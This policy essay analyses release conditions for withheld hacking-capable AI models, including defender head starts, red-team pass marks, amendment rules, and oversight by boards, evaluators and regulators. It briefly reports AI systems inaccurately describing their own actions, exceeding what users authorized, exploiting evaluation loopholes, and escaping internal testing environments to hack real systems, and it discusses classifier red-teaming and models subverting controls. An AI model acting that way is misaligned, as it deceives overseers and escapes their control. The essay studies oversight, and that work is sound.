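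Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. Nine weeks is at the short end of the range for one flaw and far below the 24 weeks for two. But many defenders had access for a longer or shorter time before the release. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March. IBM announced on May 19 that it had joined, three weeks before the public release. About 150 more organizations got access on June 2, one week before the release.

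The comparison does not show that Anthropic released the model too early, because Fable 5 had safeguards. In the game, the attacker gets the new model's full abilities when the window closes. With Fable 5, an attacker who could not get past the classifiers got answers about hacking from Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2. After nine weeks, only attackers who could defeat the classifiers had the stronger model, so the window had not really closed for the others.

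The estimated rates are also uncertain. They imply that a defender with Mythos Preview takes about seven weeks to write, test and ship a patch. In May, Anthropic reported an average of two weeks for serious flaws. If that were right, a defender would need only 5.2 weeks in total and would usually beat the attacker even after a public release. But that average covers only completed patches, and the large majority of flaws had not yet been fixed.

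The attacker's times may also be too long. Mosk describes how Mythos Preview can turn a short instruction into a working exploit with little human help. The panel's rates imply that an attacker with Mythos Preview takes more than three weeks to build an exploit from a patch, but Silvanovich thinks vendors should plan as though it takes no time. These errors could lengthen or shorten the best window. The finding that defenders benefit from going first is more reliable than any specific number of weeks. Landolt and colleagues caution that their model identifies a strategy, not a precise duration.

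### How many flaws did defenders fix in time?

Anthropic knew of patches for few of the flaws it had reported in open-source software shortly before the release of Fable 5. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's figures for May 22, 18 days before the release. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws. It considered 530 of the reported flaws serious and counted patches for 75 of those. It had confirmed another 827 serious flaws that it had not yet reported to anyone.

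Anthropic explained the small number of known patches by saying that most maintainers were still early in their 90 days and that some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. It also acknowledged that it was adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked it to send reports more slowly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier found it odd that so few flaws had patches and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

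More time helped, but less than one might hope. Anthropic (2026) listed 5,087 reported flaws and 629 patches, or about 12 percent, on its disclosure dashboard for November 2. It had almost 38,000 candidate flaws, and human review was limiting how fast it could report them. Two weeks later it disclosed that some maintainers had missed the 90-day deadline for serious flaws and that it was giving them 30 more days before publishing. A deadline is less useful if maintainers cannot meet it and the researcher does not want to enforce it.

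VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from a company that sells data on security flaws, gives a much lower figure, 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every patch that Anthropic knows maintainers have released. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) puts that broader total at 421 in September, so maintainers had released about 200 more patches in two months.

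VulnCheck's criticism of the reports' quality is harder to dismiss. Of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious and maintainers only 51.3 percent. Maintainers who cannot rely on Claude's ratings have to spend time working out which flaws to fix first.

Organizations with early access did better with their own software, which the dashboard doesn't cover. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Mosk compared firms that had access with Chinese and Russian technology firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell from 1.4 percent by about two thirds.

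The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell largely because the firms disclosed so many more flaws, while the number exploited did not change. This suggests that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, which had been a reasonable fear. Mosk also found that a smaller share of the flaws were already under attack when the firms disclosed them, as we would expect if defenders were finding flaws before attackers did. However, Anthropic did not choose its partners at random, and the study cannot show whether users installed the patches.

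The firms that had both the model and enough engineers used their early access well, while many open-source maintainers received more reports than they could handle. A longer early-access period would have helped the maintainers, but so would more staff, better severity ratings or ready-made patches, none of which requires the public to wait.

### Who should get the head start?

Early access to a strong model is valuable, so whoever chooses the defenders also chooses who gets a commercial advantage. All the launch partners had their headquarters in the United States. Some, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and could use Mythos Preview while competitors outside the program could not. Anthropic's terms exclude companies controlled from China or Russia, so Cisco got access but its Chinese rival Huawei was ineligible. Mosk concludes that the restricted release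 made software security unequal between countries.

Independent researchers who earn money by finding flaws were also left with weaker tools. Those who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it after the launch. They moved to other companies' software rather than leaving the market, and reported about two and a half times as many flaws there as before. Some firms without access therefore benefited indirectly from the program.

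Starting with large software makers makes sense because a repair to a widely used operating system or browser protects everyone who installs it, including a competitor's customers. This reason is weaker for a bank, whose repairs mostly protect itself and its own customers. An outsider could reasonably ask why JPMorganChase was among the first partners and a smaller bank was not.

Admitting more defenders would be fairer, but it would also give attackers more ways to reach the model. If each organization had a one in 1,000 chance of letting an attacker in during the window, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5 percent with 50 organizations and 18 percent with 200.

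A lab can partly avoid this problem by sharing what the model finds without giving access to the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reported that Anthropic began using Mythos 5 in August 2026 to scan code for business customers, who received the results but not direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. Customers of a scanning service cannot ask the model to plan an attack, but a list of flaws in widely used code would still be valuable to a thief. If Anthropic had offered such a service in April, smaller companies could have had most of the benefit of the defender window without becoming partners.

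## What should the conditions for release say?

A lab that withholds a model should set other release conditions besides early access for defenders. Suppose a lab has finished Model X, which is unusually good at hacking, and wants to publish a full set of release conditions on the day it announces the model. The example conditions and numbers below are invented. Another lab might choose different numbers, but it would have to make the same decisions.

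### The danger

> We are withholding Model X because people with little training could use it to find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working exploits for them. These conditions also cover any other model of ours that can do this.

The first sentence makes it harder for the lab to change its reason for withholding the model later. If a rival launches while the lab's misuse classifiers are still weak, the lab may be tempted to decide that its main worry was a different problem that it has since fixed.

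The second sentence covers successors. Anthropic ruled out general release for Mythos Preview by name, then released Fable 5, a restricted form of an even stronger model. Cheaper models also catch up. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic launched in September 2026, was its first mid-range model to need the hacking safeguards built for stronger models, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet.

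A release condition that names a specific danger can be too narrow. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but held it back in late September. Yicai reported that the model had got worse on two safety tests. It did not always describe its own actions accurately, and it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorized. A condition about hacking by users would not have covered either problem. The lab should therefore be free to add dangers to its list while it withholds the model, but not to remove any.

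### The test

> Before general release, outside testers will make 300 attempts to get a working exploit from the public version of Model X, with its safeguards on. A skilled tester may spend up to a day on each attempt. Model X passes if every attempt fails. We will publish the result of every round of testing, including any that Model X fails.

A lab that sets no pass mark can lower its standard without anyone noticing. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Outsiders do not know what the bar was, so they cannot tell whether a later version has cleared it.

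If all 300 attempts fail, that is good evidence that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts succeed, because at a 1 percent success rate the chance of 300 failures is only about 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰). This assumes the attempts are independent, which is optimistic if the same few people make them. But attackers can try more often than testers. If 1 attempt in 200 succeeds, a group that makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly get an exploit, so the lab also needs account checks and monitoring to stop people from trying that many times.

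A lab in a hurry may retake the test without improving its safeguards. Safeguards that fail once in 200 attempts have about a 22 percent chance of passing a round. If the lab tried five times, it would have a 72 percent chance of passing at least once. Publishing every round would expose the retakes, and the testers should use new tasks each time so that the lab cannot prepare for them.

The lab should not choose testers who depend on it. Anthropic already has suitable rules for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. The reviewing organization must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, the people doing the review must not have close personal relationships with anyone there, and the organization's revenue should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

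### A goal that Anthropic could have missed

A lab can commit to a measurable result, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it set a red-teaming goal for January 1, 2027. In the May version of its roadmap, Anthropic described the goal as a method of attacking its own safeguards that would outperform the combined contributions of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty. It expected to automate much of the work.

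In October Anthropic reported that an automated red-teaming system had met the goal. Anthropic took eight questions from the bounties on its biological weapons classifiers and, for each question and each of three generations of the classifiers, compared the system's attack with the best human submission. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied one. It needed 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks to months.

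This result is unlikely to be luck. The 24 contests are not independent, because an attack that works on one generation of classifiers may work on the next. But even counting only the eight questions, an evenly matched system would have only a 1 in 256 chance of coming out ahead on all of them.

Like its deadline and measure of success, the goal's use of human attackers as the standard is worth copying. This standard should stay useful for longer than a fixed score because human attackers improve as they learn new techniques.

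The result is less informative about safety. It measures the strength of the attacks rather than the classifiers, and a system that finds better attacks than people did is, if anything, a reason to worry about the classifiers. It concerns biology, so it is little evidence about safeguards against hacking. The best submission on each question also doesn't reflect everything the participants found, and together they may have found a wider variety of weaknesses. Anthropic judged that the system's findings were more substantial overall, but it was evaluating its own work and had not yet published the detailed account it planned. The update also didn't say whether the system had learned from the human submissions.

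For Model X, such a system could make thousands of attempts cheaply while the lab improves its safeguards. The system should not replace the outside testers, because if the lab repeatedly adjusts its classifiers to stop one attacker, they may not stop others.

### Fixed tests or safety cases?

The main alternative to a fixed test is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic has moved toward safety cases since 2024, and much of the argument against fixed tests comes from its experience.

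Tests can become outdated. Anthropic's first safety policy required stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain ability to survive and copy itself without human help. A year later, according to its policy's changelog, Anthropic concluded that this level of ability did not justify those safeguards and made it a trigger for further testing instead. Models and labs can also game tests. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, and a lab can train a classifier on the same tasks that the testers will use. A requirement may even prove impossible to meet. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold safety margin that the company's methods could not reliably establish.

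With a safety case, the lab may end up judging its own argument. Mowshowitz objected that under Anthropic's current policy, "They decide what is a good argument", and that a lab can always convince itself if the matter is important enough. Anthropic partly agrees. It acknowledges in the policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. In February 2026 Anthropic described the assessments it needed to rule out one threshold as "more subjective than we would like".

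The objections to fixed tests are weaker for release conditions than for safety policies. In 2023 Anthropic was trying to write rules for models several generations away, whereas the lab in this example already has Model X. It can run the test on the day of the announcement, publish the starting score and get some idea of whether the pass mark is within reach. The test also only has to stay useful until the lab releases the model, which may be just months later.

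The lab should use both methods, for different purposes.

> Model X must pass the test, and outside reviewers must accept our written argument that it is safe to release. We cannot release Model X if it fails the test, even if the reviewers accept the argument.

The test covers the danger the lab has named, and everyone can see whether the model passed. The argument covers what the test leaves out, such as whether the tasks still resemble real attacks, whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test, and whether new dangers have appeared. Yicai reported that when Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5, it acknowledged that no set of evaluations reliably catches every possible failure.

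Giving both the test and the reviewers a veto will sometimes hold back a safe model. This seems acceptable for Model X, since defenders already have access and the public loses less by waiting. If the test is faulty, the lab should change it openly, under the amendment rule below, instead of arguing that the result does not matter.

### Dates

> The organizations on our published list will have Model X for at least 12 weeks before general release, counted from the day the last of them gets access.

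The lab should fix the length of the window before a rival launches, because 12 weeks may be most of the lab's lead. Lotz quotes Amodei's remark that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

The window's starting date matters as much as its length. Twelve weeks from the announcement of Mythos Preview would have ended on June 30, 2026. Twelve weeks from June 2, when about 150 more organizations got access, would have ended on August 25. If the conditions don't define the starting date, the lab could choose whichever one suited it. The window can also fail if the lab treats its last day as a launch date, because the window is only a minimum and Model X still has to pass the test.

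> Every 60 days we will publish the latest test results, the number of reported flaws that vendors have patched, and our reasons for releasing Model X or continuing to withhold it. If we publish nothing, Model X stays withheld.

A review date obliges the lab to explain itself, but not to release the model. This protects the public from a rushed launch and users from a lab that quietly forgets its promise. Anthropic has set itself a similar obligation to publish, by January 15, 2027, either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one.

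Such reports can be candid. In October Anthropic retired an alignment goal due on October 1 and admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than intended. But a lab can also fill a report with descriptions of meetings and new projects, so the specimen lists the figures a report must contain.

### Steps of access and rivals

> We will give Model X first to at most 50 organizations, then to at most 2,000 vetted users, and then to the public. Before each step we will publish all known cases of misuse and compare the risk with what it was before anyone outside the lab had access.

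The limits on numbers stop the lab from expanding its trusted access program into what is effectively a public launch. The comparison with the starting point keeps small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed.

But good behavior by vetted users is weak evidence about what the public will do. The safeguards may differ too. Since October 2024, Anthropic has required intensive red-teaming for models on general access, but has allowed access controls and monitoring for sufficiently trusted users. A lab that relied on access controls and monitoring for its first 2,000 users would still know little about how well its public safeguards worked.

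> If a rival's model has had the same hacking ability on general release for 30 days, with its safeguards on, we may shorten the defender window to six weeks, but we will not lower the pass mark.

This competitor clause allows an exception only where a rival's launch has changed the facts relevant to release. A head start helps defenders less once attackers have a similar model, but the rival's launch does not strengthen the lab's own safeguards. Outside testers should compare the two models. The clause will be hardest to follow if the rival's safeguards are poor, because the lab may then lose customers to a less safe product for months and will probably want to change the pass mark.

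### Who decides

> The chief executive and the safety officer must each approve general release in writing. If they disagree, Model X stays withheld unless every director who owns no shares in the lab votes to release it. We will publish both sets of reasons.

This specimen clause is meant for disagreements like the one at Google over whether Bard was ready, and it makes waiting the default. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve its risk assessments, but its policy has no procedure for when they disagree.

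A chief executive who can dismiss the safety officer can still get the answer they want by appointing someone else. The lab could require the same directors to approve any dismissal while a model is withheld. An officer may also refuse release too readily, since refusing avoids the risk of being blamed for a disaster. Publishing the officer's reasons gives the directors and everyone else a chance to notice if this happens.

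### Use inside the lab

> Until general release, our staff will use Model X only to find flaws, write patches and test safeguards, in monitored systems without open internet access.

Staff will want to use their best model for everything, especially if a rival is ahead. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their internal testing environments, and that some hacked into real systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out different precautions for each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against large-scale misuse after release.

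The specimen lists permitted uses because forbidden ones are easy to define too narrowly. For example, a ban on training a successor would still allow many smaller experiments that prepare for one. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research while it was delaying its next pretraining run, and Amodei expected that research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to Rojas.

Outsiders cannot see whether staff obey such a rule, but an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with nearly the same access as an employee, could check. Johnson reports that Anthropic has brought in SecureBio and Accenture on these terms, in addition to METR.

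### After release

> If someone finds a way past the safeguards that works in at least 3 of 10 attempts, we will block all hacking-related requests from the public within 24 hours. If we cannot repair the safeguards within seven days, only vetted users will have access to Model X until we can.

Withdrawing a released model is harder than withholding it, because customers have built products on it and the lab depends on their payments. Temporary withdrawal is still feasible, as the interruption of access to Fable 5 in June 2026 showed. A numerical trigger for withdrawal leaves less room to argue that a weakness is not serious.

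Labs can try gentler measures first. Anthropic's plans, published in 2024, described fixing a newly discovered weakness quickly or, if that was not possible, adjusting the model's instructions in the meantime. The seven-day limit applies if such measures fail. It does not help if an attacker finds a weakness and keeps it secret, so the lab also has to look for signs of misuse and pay people who report problems.

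### Changing the conditions

All these conditions are of little use if the lab can rewrite them the week before a launch. They therefore need an amendment rule.

> A change that makes release easier will not apply to Model X until 90 days after we publish the change. We will give our reasons and state whether we were meeting the old condition. A change that makes release harder applies immediately. This rule also covers new interpretations of the conditions and changes to the rule itself.

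A stricter version would never let an easier condition apply to a model the lab was already withholding. This would remove the temptation to amend the condition, but it could also leave the lab with a condition that had become impossible to meet. For example, Model X could never pass a test that required software that no longer existed. A notice period lets the lab change such a condition, but too slowly to help it respond to a particular launch.

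The notice a lab gives before easing a release condition should be longer than the time it needs to finish the safeguards. With 90 days' notice, a lab whose safeguards need two more months would release sooner by finishing them than by easing the condition. If the safeguards need a year, easing the condition would still save the lab nine months, so it should choose a longer notice period. The lab could use an escape clause with a penalty in an emergency, but it should define in advance what counts as one.

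Anthropic has a much weaker rule. It only has to publish a new version of its safety policy by the day that version takes effect, so it could announce an easier requirement and rely on it the same day.

A change to Anthropic's roadmap shows why timing matters even when the reason is good. On May 5, 2026, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of its ambitious security projects from May 15 to September 30. It said it wanted to spend the resources on broader security improvements, which it expected to be more valuable. That may have been the right decision, but Anthropic made the change ten days before it would have had to report whether it had met the deadline. Under a notice rule, it would have reported missing the May deadline and given the same explanation, which would have been slightly embarrassing but would not have harmed the work.

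Labs can also get around an amendment rule by reinterpreting the policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for judgment calls about how to interpret its policy. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the placeholder tasks its policy specified for testing models' autonomy, although the policy could have been read as requiring a formal change first. Anthropic thought the new tasks were better, and they may have been. But a lab that can replace tests through interpretation could choose an easier test instead of lowering the pass mark, so the specimen treats new interpretations as changes.

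A lab might also give notice of an easier condition on the day it announces the model, in case it wants one later. To prevent this, each notice should respond to a specific problem and expire if the lab does not use it within a month after it takes effect.

### The 2026 conditions against the list

The table compares the specimen conditions with what Anthropic announced about Mythos Preview in April 2026 and about its pauses in November. "Missing" means that Anthropic is not known to have stated such a condition publicly, though it may have had internal rules.

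| Element | Mythos Preview, April | Pauses, November |
|---|---|---|
| Named danger | Present: finding and exploiting software flaws | Partly: misuse, without naming the kind |
| Test, pass mark and tester | Missing | Missing: a "standard" for classifiers, but not what it was |
| Minimum defender window | Partly: early access, but no minimum | Missing |
| Review date | Partly: a report within 90 days, but not on release | Partly: January for pretraining, none for release |
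| Steps of access | Partly: partners first, new safeguards tried on an Opus model | Missing for the public release |
| Competitor clause | Missing | Missing |
| Who decides | Partly: general company rules, no procedure for disagreement | Partly: the same rules |
| Limits on internal use | Missing | Partly: limited use of one unnamed model, and a trial 14-day wait before research use |
| Triggers for withdrawal | Missing | Missing |
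| Amendment rule | Missing | Missing |

The most serious gap is the missing test. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that its findings would inform the release of future models and their safeguards, but it did not say what finding would be good enough. The missing competitor clause matters least, since Anthropic did not make either decision depend on rivals, though it did not rule out citing them later.

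Anthropic could have published a target for its safeguards in April, even if it did not yet have any to test. For example, it could have promised that no public version of a Mythos-class model would score higher on a named hacking test than Opus 4.6, the best model it was then selling. Anyone with access to the test could have checked this in June. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores for Fable 5.2, the public model, with its safeguards on unless otherwise noted. Such scores would reflect only ordinary requests, so Anthropic would still have needed testers who tried to defeat the safeguards.

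By November Anthropic had months of experience with such safeguards on public models, so the missing pass mark is harder to excuse. It could have published the required success rate without describing the classifiers' weaknesses, which it may have feared would help attackers. The November measures improved on April's by covering training and internal use. Anthropic could publish the standard for its classifiers in January, when it decides whether to begin pretraining.

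## Who can hold a lab to its conditions?

Release conditions like those for Model X matter only if someone can act when the lab breaks them. That could be someone inside the lab, an outsider the lab has invited in, a government, or someone with money at stake. Governments have blocked or interrupted access to AI models for other reasons, but nobody is publicly known to have stopped a leading lab from releasing a model because the lab had broken its own conditions.

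| Who | What prompts them to act | The most they can do | Can the lab undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Briefings, staff reports, proposed policy changes | Dismiss the chief executive | Sometimes, if staff and investors revolt |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | A Risk Report that relies heavily on rivals' behavior | Refuse to approve the report | Yes, the board can change the policy |
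| Responsible officer | Each risk assessment | Refuse approval | Yes, by appointing someone else |
| Staff | A suspected breach | Report it, go public or resign | Not easily |
| Reviewers and embedded evaluators | An agreed schedule and scope | Publish criticism | Partly, through redactions or by ending the agreement |
| California and New York | A false statement or a broken policy | Seek a fine | No |
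| European Commission | A breach of the AI Act | Fine the lab or order a model off the EU market | Only by winning in court |
| Investors | A misleading statement and a fall in the share price | Win damages | No, but the lab can promise less |

### Directors and trustees

A board can dismiss the chief executive, but employees may be able to force it to reverse the decision. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Almost all the company's employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. A board that blocked a popular launch could face the same kind of revolt, although the OpenAI dispute was not about a withheld model.

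Since September 2024, OpenAI's board has had a Safety and Security Committee with authority to delay a launch. The committee is not publicly known to have used that authority.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust should be harder to pressure because its trustees own no shares in the company. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it planned for the trustees to eventually choose a majority of the board, but choosing directors is a slow way to stop an imminent launch. Anthropic also allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

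In April 2026, version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. But the trust still votes only on decisions that depend heavily on marginal risk, and Anthropic informs it of the others afterwards. The trust has no vote when Anthropic justifies a release by saying its safeguards are good enough, as it did for Fable 5. The board can also rewrite the policy, including the trust's powers under it, without the trust's approval, though it must consult the trust first.

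### The responsible officer and the staff

The Responsible Scaling Officer is better placed than the trust to stop a release in time, because the officer must approve risk assessments and the release decisions based on them. But the officer is an employee, and the policy gives the officer no special protection against dismissal.

Other employees can report a suspected breach, anonymously if they wish. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect them from retaliation, and to offer more than one recipient for reports, including a director if the complaint is about the officer. It sends the board a quarterly summary and must tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Reports, so they can see whether the public version leaves out something important. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions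 an outside review of whether it followed the policy's procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right.

Staff cannot veto a release, but they have a good deal of informal power because a lab cannot easily replace its best researchers. They brought Altman back, and they can talk to journalists, as some did to Mills. However, many employees own shares and would profit from a successful launch.

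### Reviewers of Risk Reports

An outside reviewer can find errors that the lab missed or preferred not to mention. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models inside the company. METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim, but still agreed with it because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests.

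METR published this review in May 2026, about three months after Opus 4.6 went on sale. The current policy does not require reviewers to finish before a release. Anthropic sends them a Risk Report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, then asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may later require this. A review published after a launch can still influence the next decision, but it can't delay the release of the model it covers.

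METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also examined the August Risk Report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to the public report, AI had sped up progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

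Readers of the public report could not have known how close the estimate was. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The review may have contributed to that decision, but Anthropic could have reached it without METR.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators can investigate directly, while reviewers of a finished report have to rely on what the lab put in it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the model behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about how the company monitors its models or responds to a warning.

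Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, which now has employee-like access, would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explained that six people from METR work in Anthropic's offices and that the company cannot veto their reports. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that Anthropic can still require the evaluators to remove some sensitive findings.

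METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms which important evidence was missing. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That worry is legitimate, since publishing research secrets could make the race faster, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

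Some people do not trust METR to be tough enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

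METR can partly answer the criticism about its staff and independence. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to models. In August, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which lets it hire more people. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but has no power to make it delay a release.

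OpenAI's program gives its evaluators less. In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organizations but thought the program fell short of Altman's promise.

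NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the organizations evaluating OpenAI seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage most whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

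Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the findings. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. The pilot is unpaid and lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff and any additional access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. The ban covers a withheld model in internal use, so Transluce could not tell the public if OpenAI was breaking its conditions for that model.

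Transluce will, however, give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a launch. This is better than relying on publicity alone, if the committee is willing to act.

### State laws and the EU code

A lab cannot cancel a law the way it can cancel an agreement with evaluators. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a policy on catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice gives them a recognized way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

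The table compares the maximum penalties with one month's revenue at a lab earning $14 billion a year, the rate Anthropic reported in February 2026.

| Law | If the lab changes its policy | If the lab breaks its policy | Maximum penalty | Share of a month's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change | The state attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | 0.09% |
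| RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The state attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.09% to 0.26% |
| EU AI Act and code | Under the code, it must send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days of approving it | The Commission can act if the lab has also breached the AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | 36% |

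The American fines are too small to deter a large lab by themselves. If a month's delay reduced the lab's revenue for that month by 1 percent, the lab would lose about $12 million, or 12 times California's maximum fine for one violation. New York's legislature had passed a version of its law with fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated both away. A lawsuit could still hurt a lab's reputation, and a lab could be fined for more than one violation.

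A larger gap is that SB 53 requires a lab to follow its current policy, which may differ from the one it had when it withheld the model. The lab can relax a condition, release the model, and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change. SB 53 also doesn't cover every promise. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, so violating its RSP doesn't automatically violate SB 53. A condition in a blog post might not count as part of the legal policy, although the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

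SB 53 may hold labs to their conditions more through information than through fines. A lab must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time of its release, and must regularly send summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally to the state. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks from retaliation when they report a serious danger.

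The EU has much stronger powers. Labs that signed the code have promised to go ahead with a model only if they judge its serious risks acceptable, and to report on it to the AI Office around the time of release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers, and it can order them to restrict or withdraw a model. But its orders apply only to the European market, so a lab could still sell the model elsewhere.

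European privacy regulators have shown that authorities can delay or suspend a release. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. That year Google also postponed Bard's EU launch after Ireland's regulator complained that it had received too little information. Both services became available after the companies made changes. In the United States, the Commerce Department used export controls, which were designed for a different purpose, to interrupt access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

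### Testing, pledges and proposed laws

Governments also test models before release. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US government body now called CAISI access to major new models before and after launch. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. The testers can warn a lab about a weakness, but the agreements do not let them forbid a release.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several labs signed in 2026, also consists of pledges. According to Anthropic, the labs promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI describes its pilots as a way to keep that promise.

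Companies' record on earlier pledges to the White House gives some idea of what to expect. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies that made eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. It divides the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company got one point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had kept that promise, and zero otherwise.

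The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 scored zero. This commitment is the most relevant to withholding a model, since a thief could release a model that the lab had withheld.

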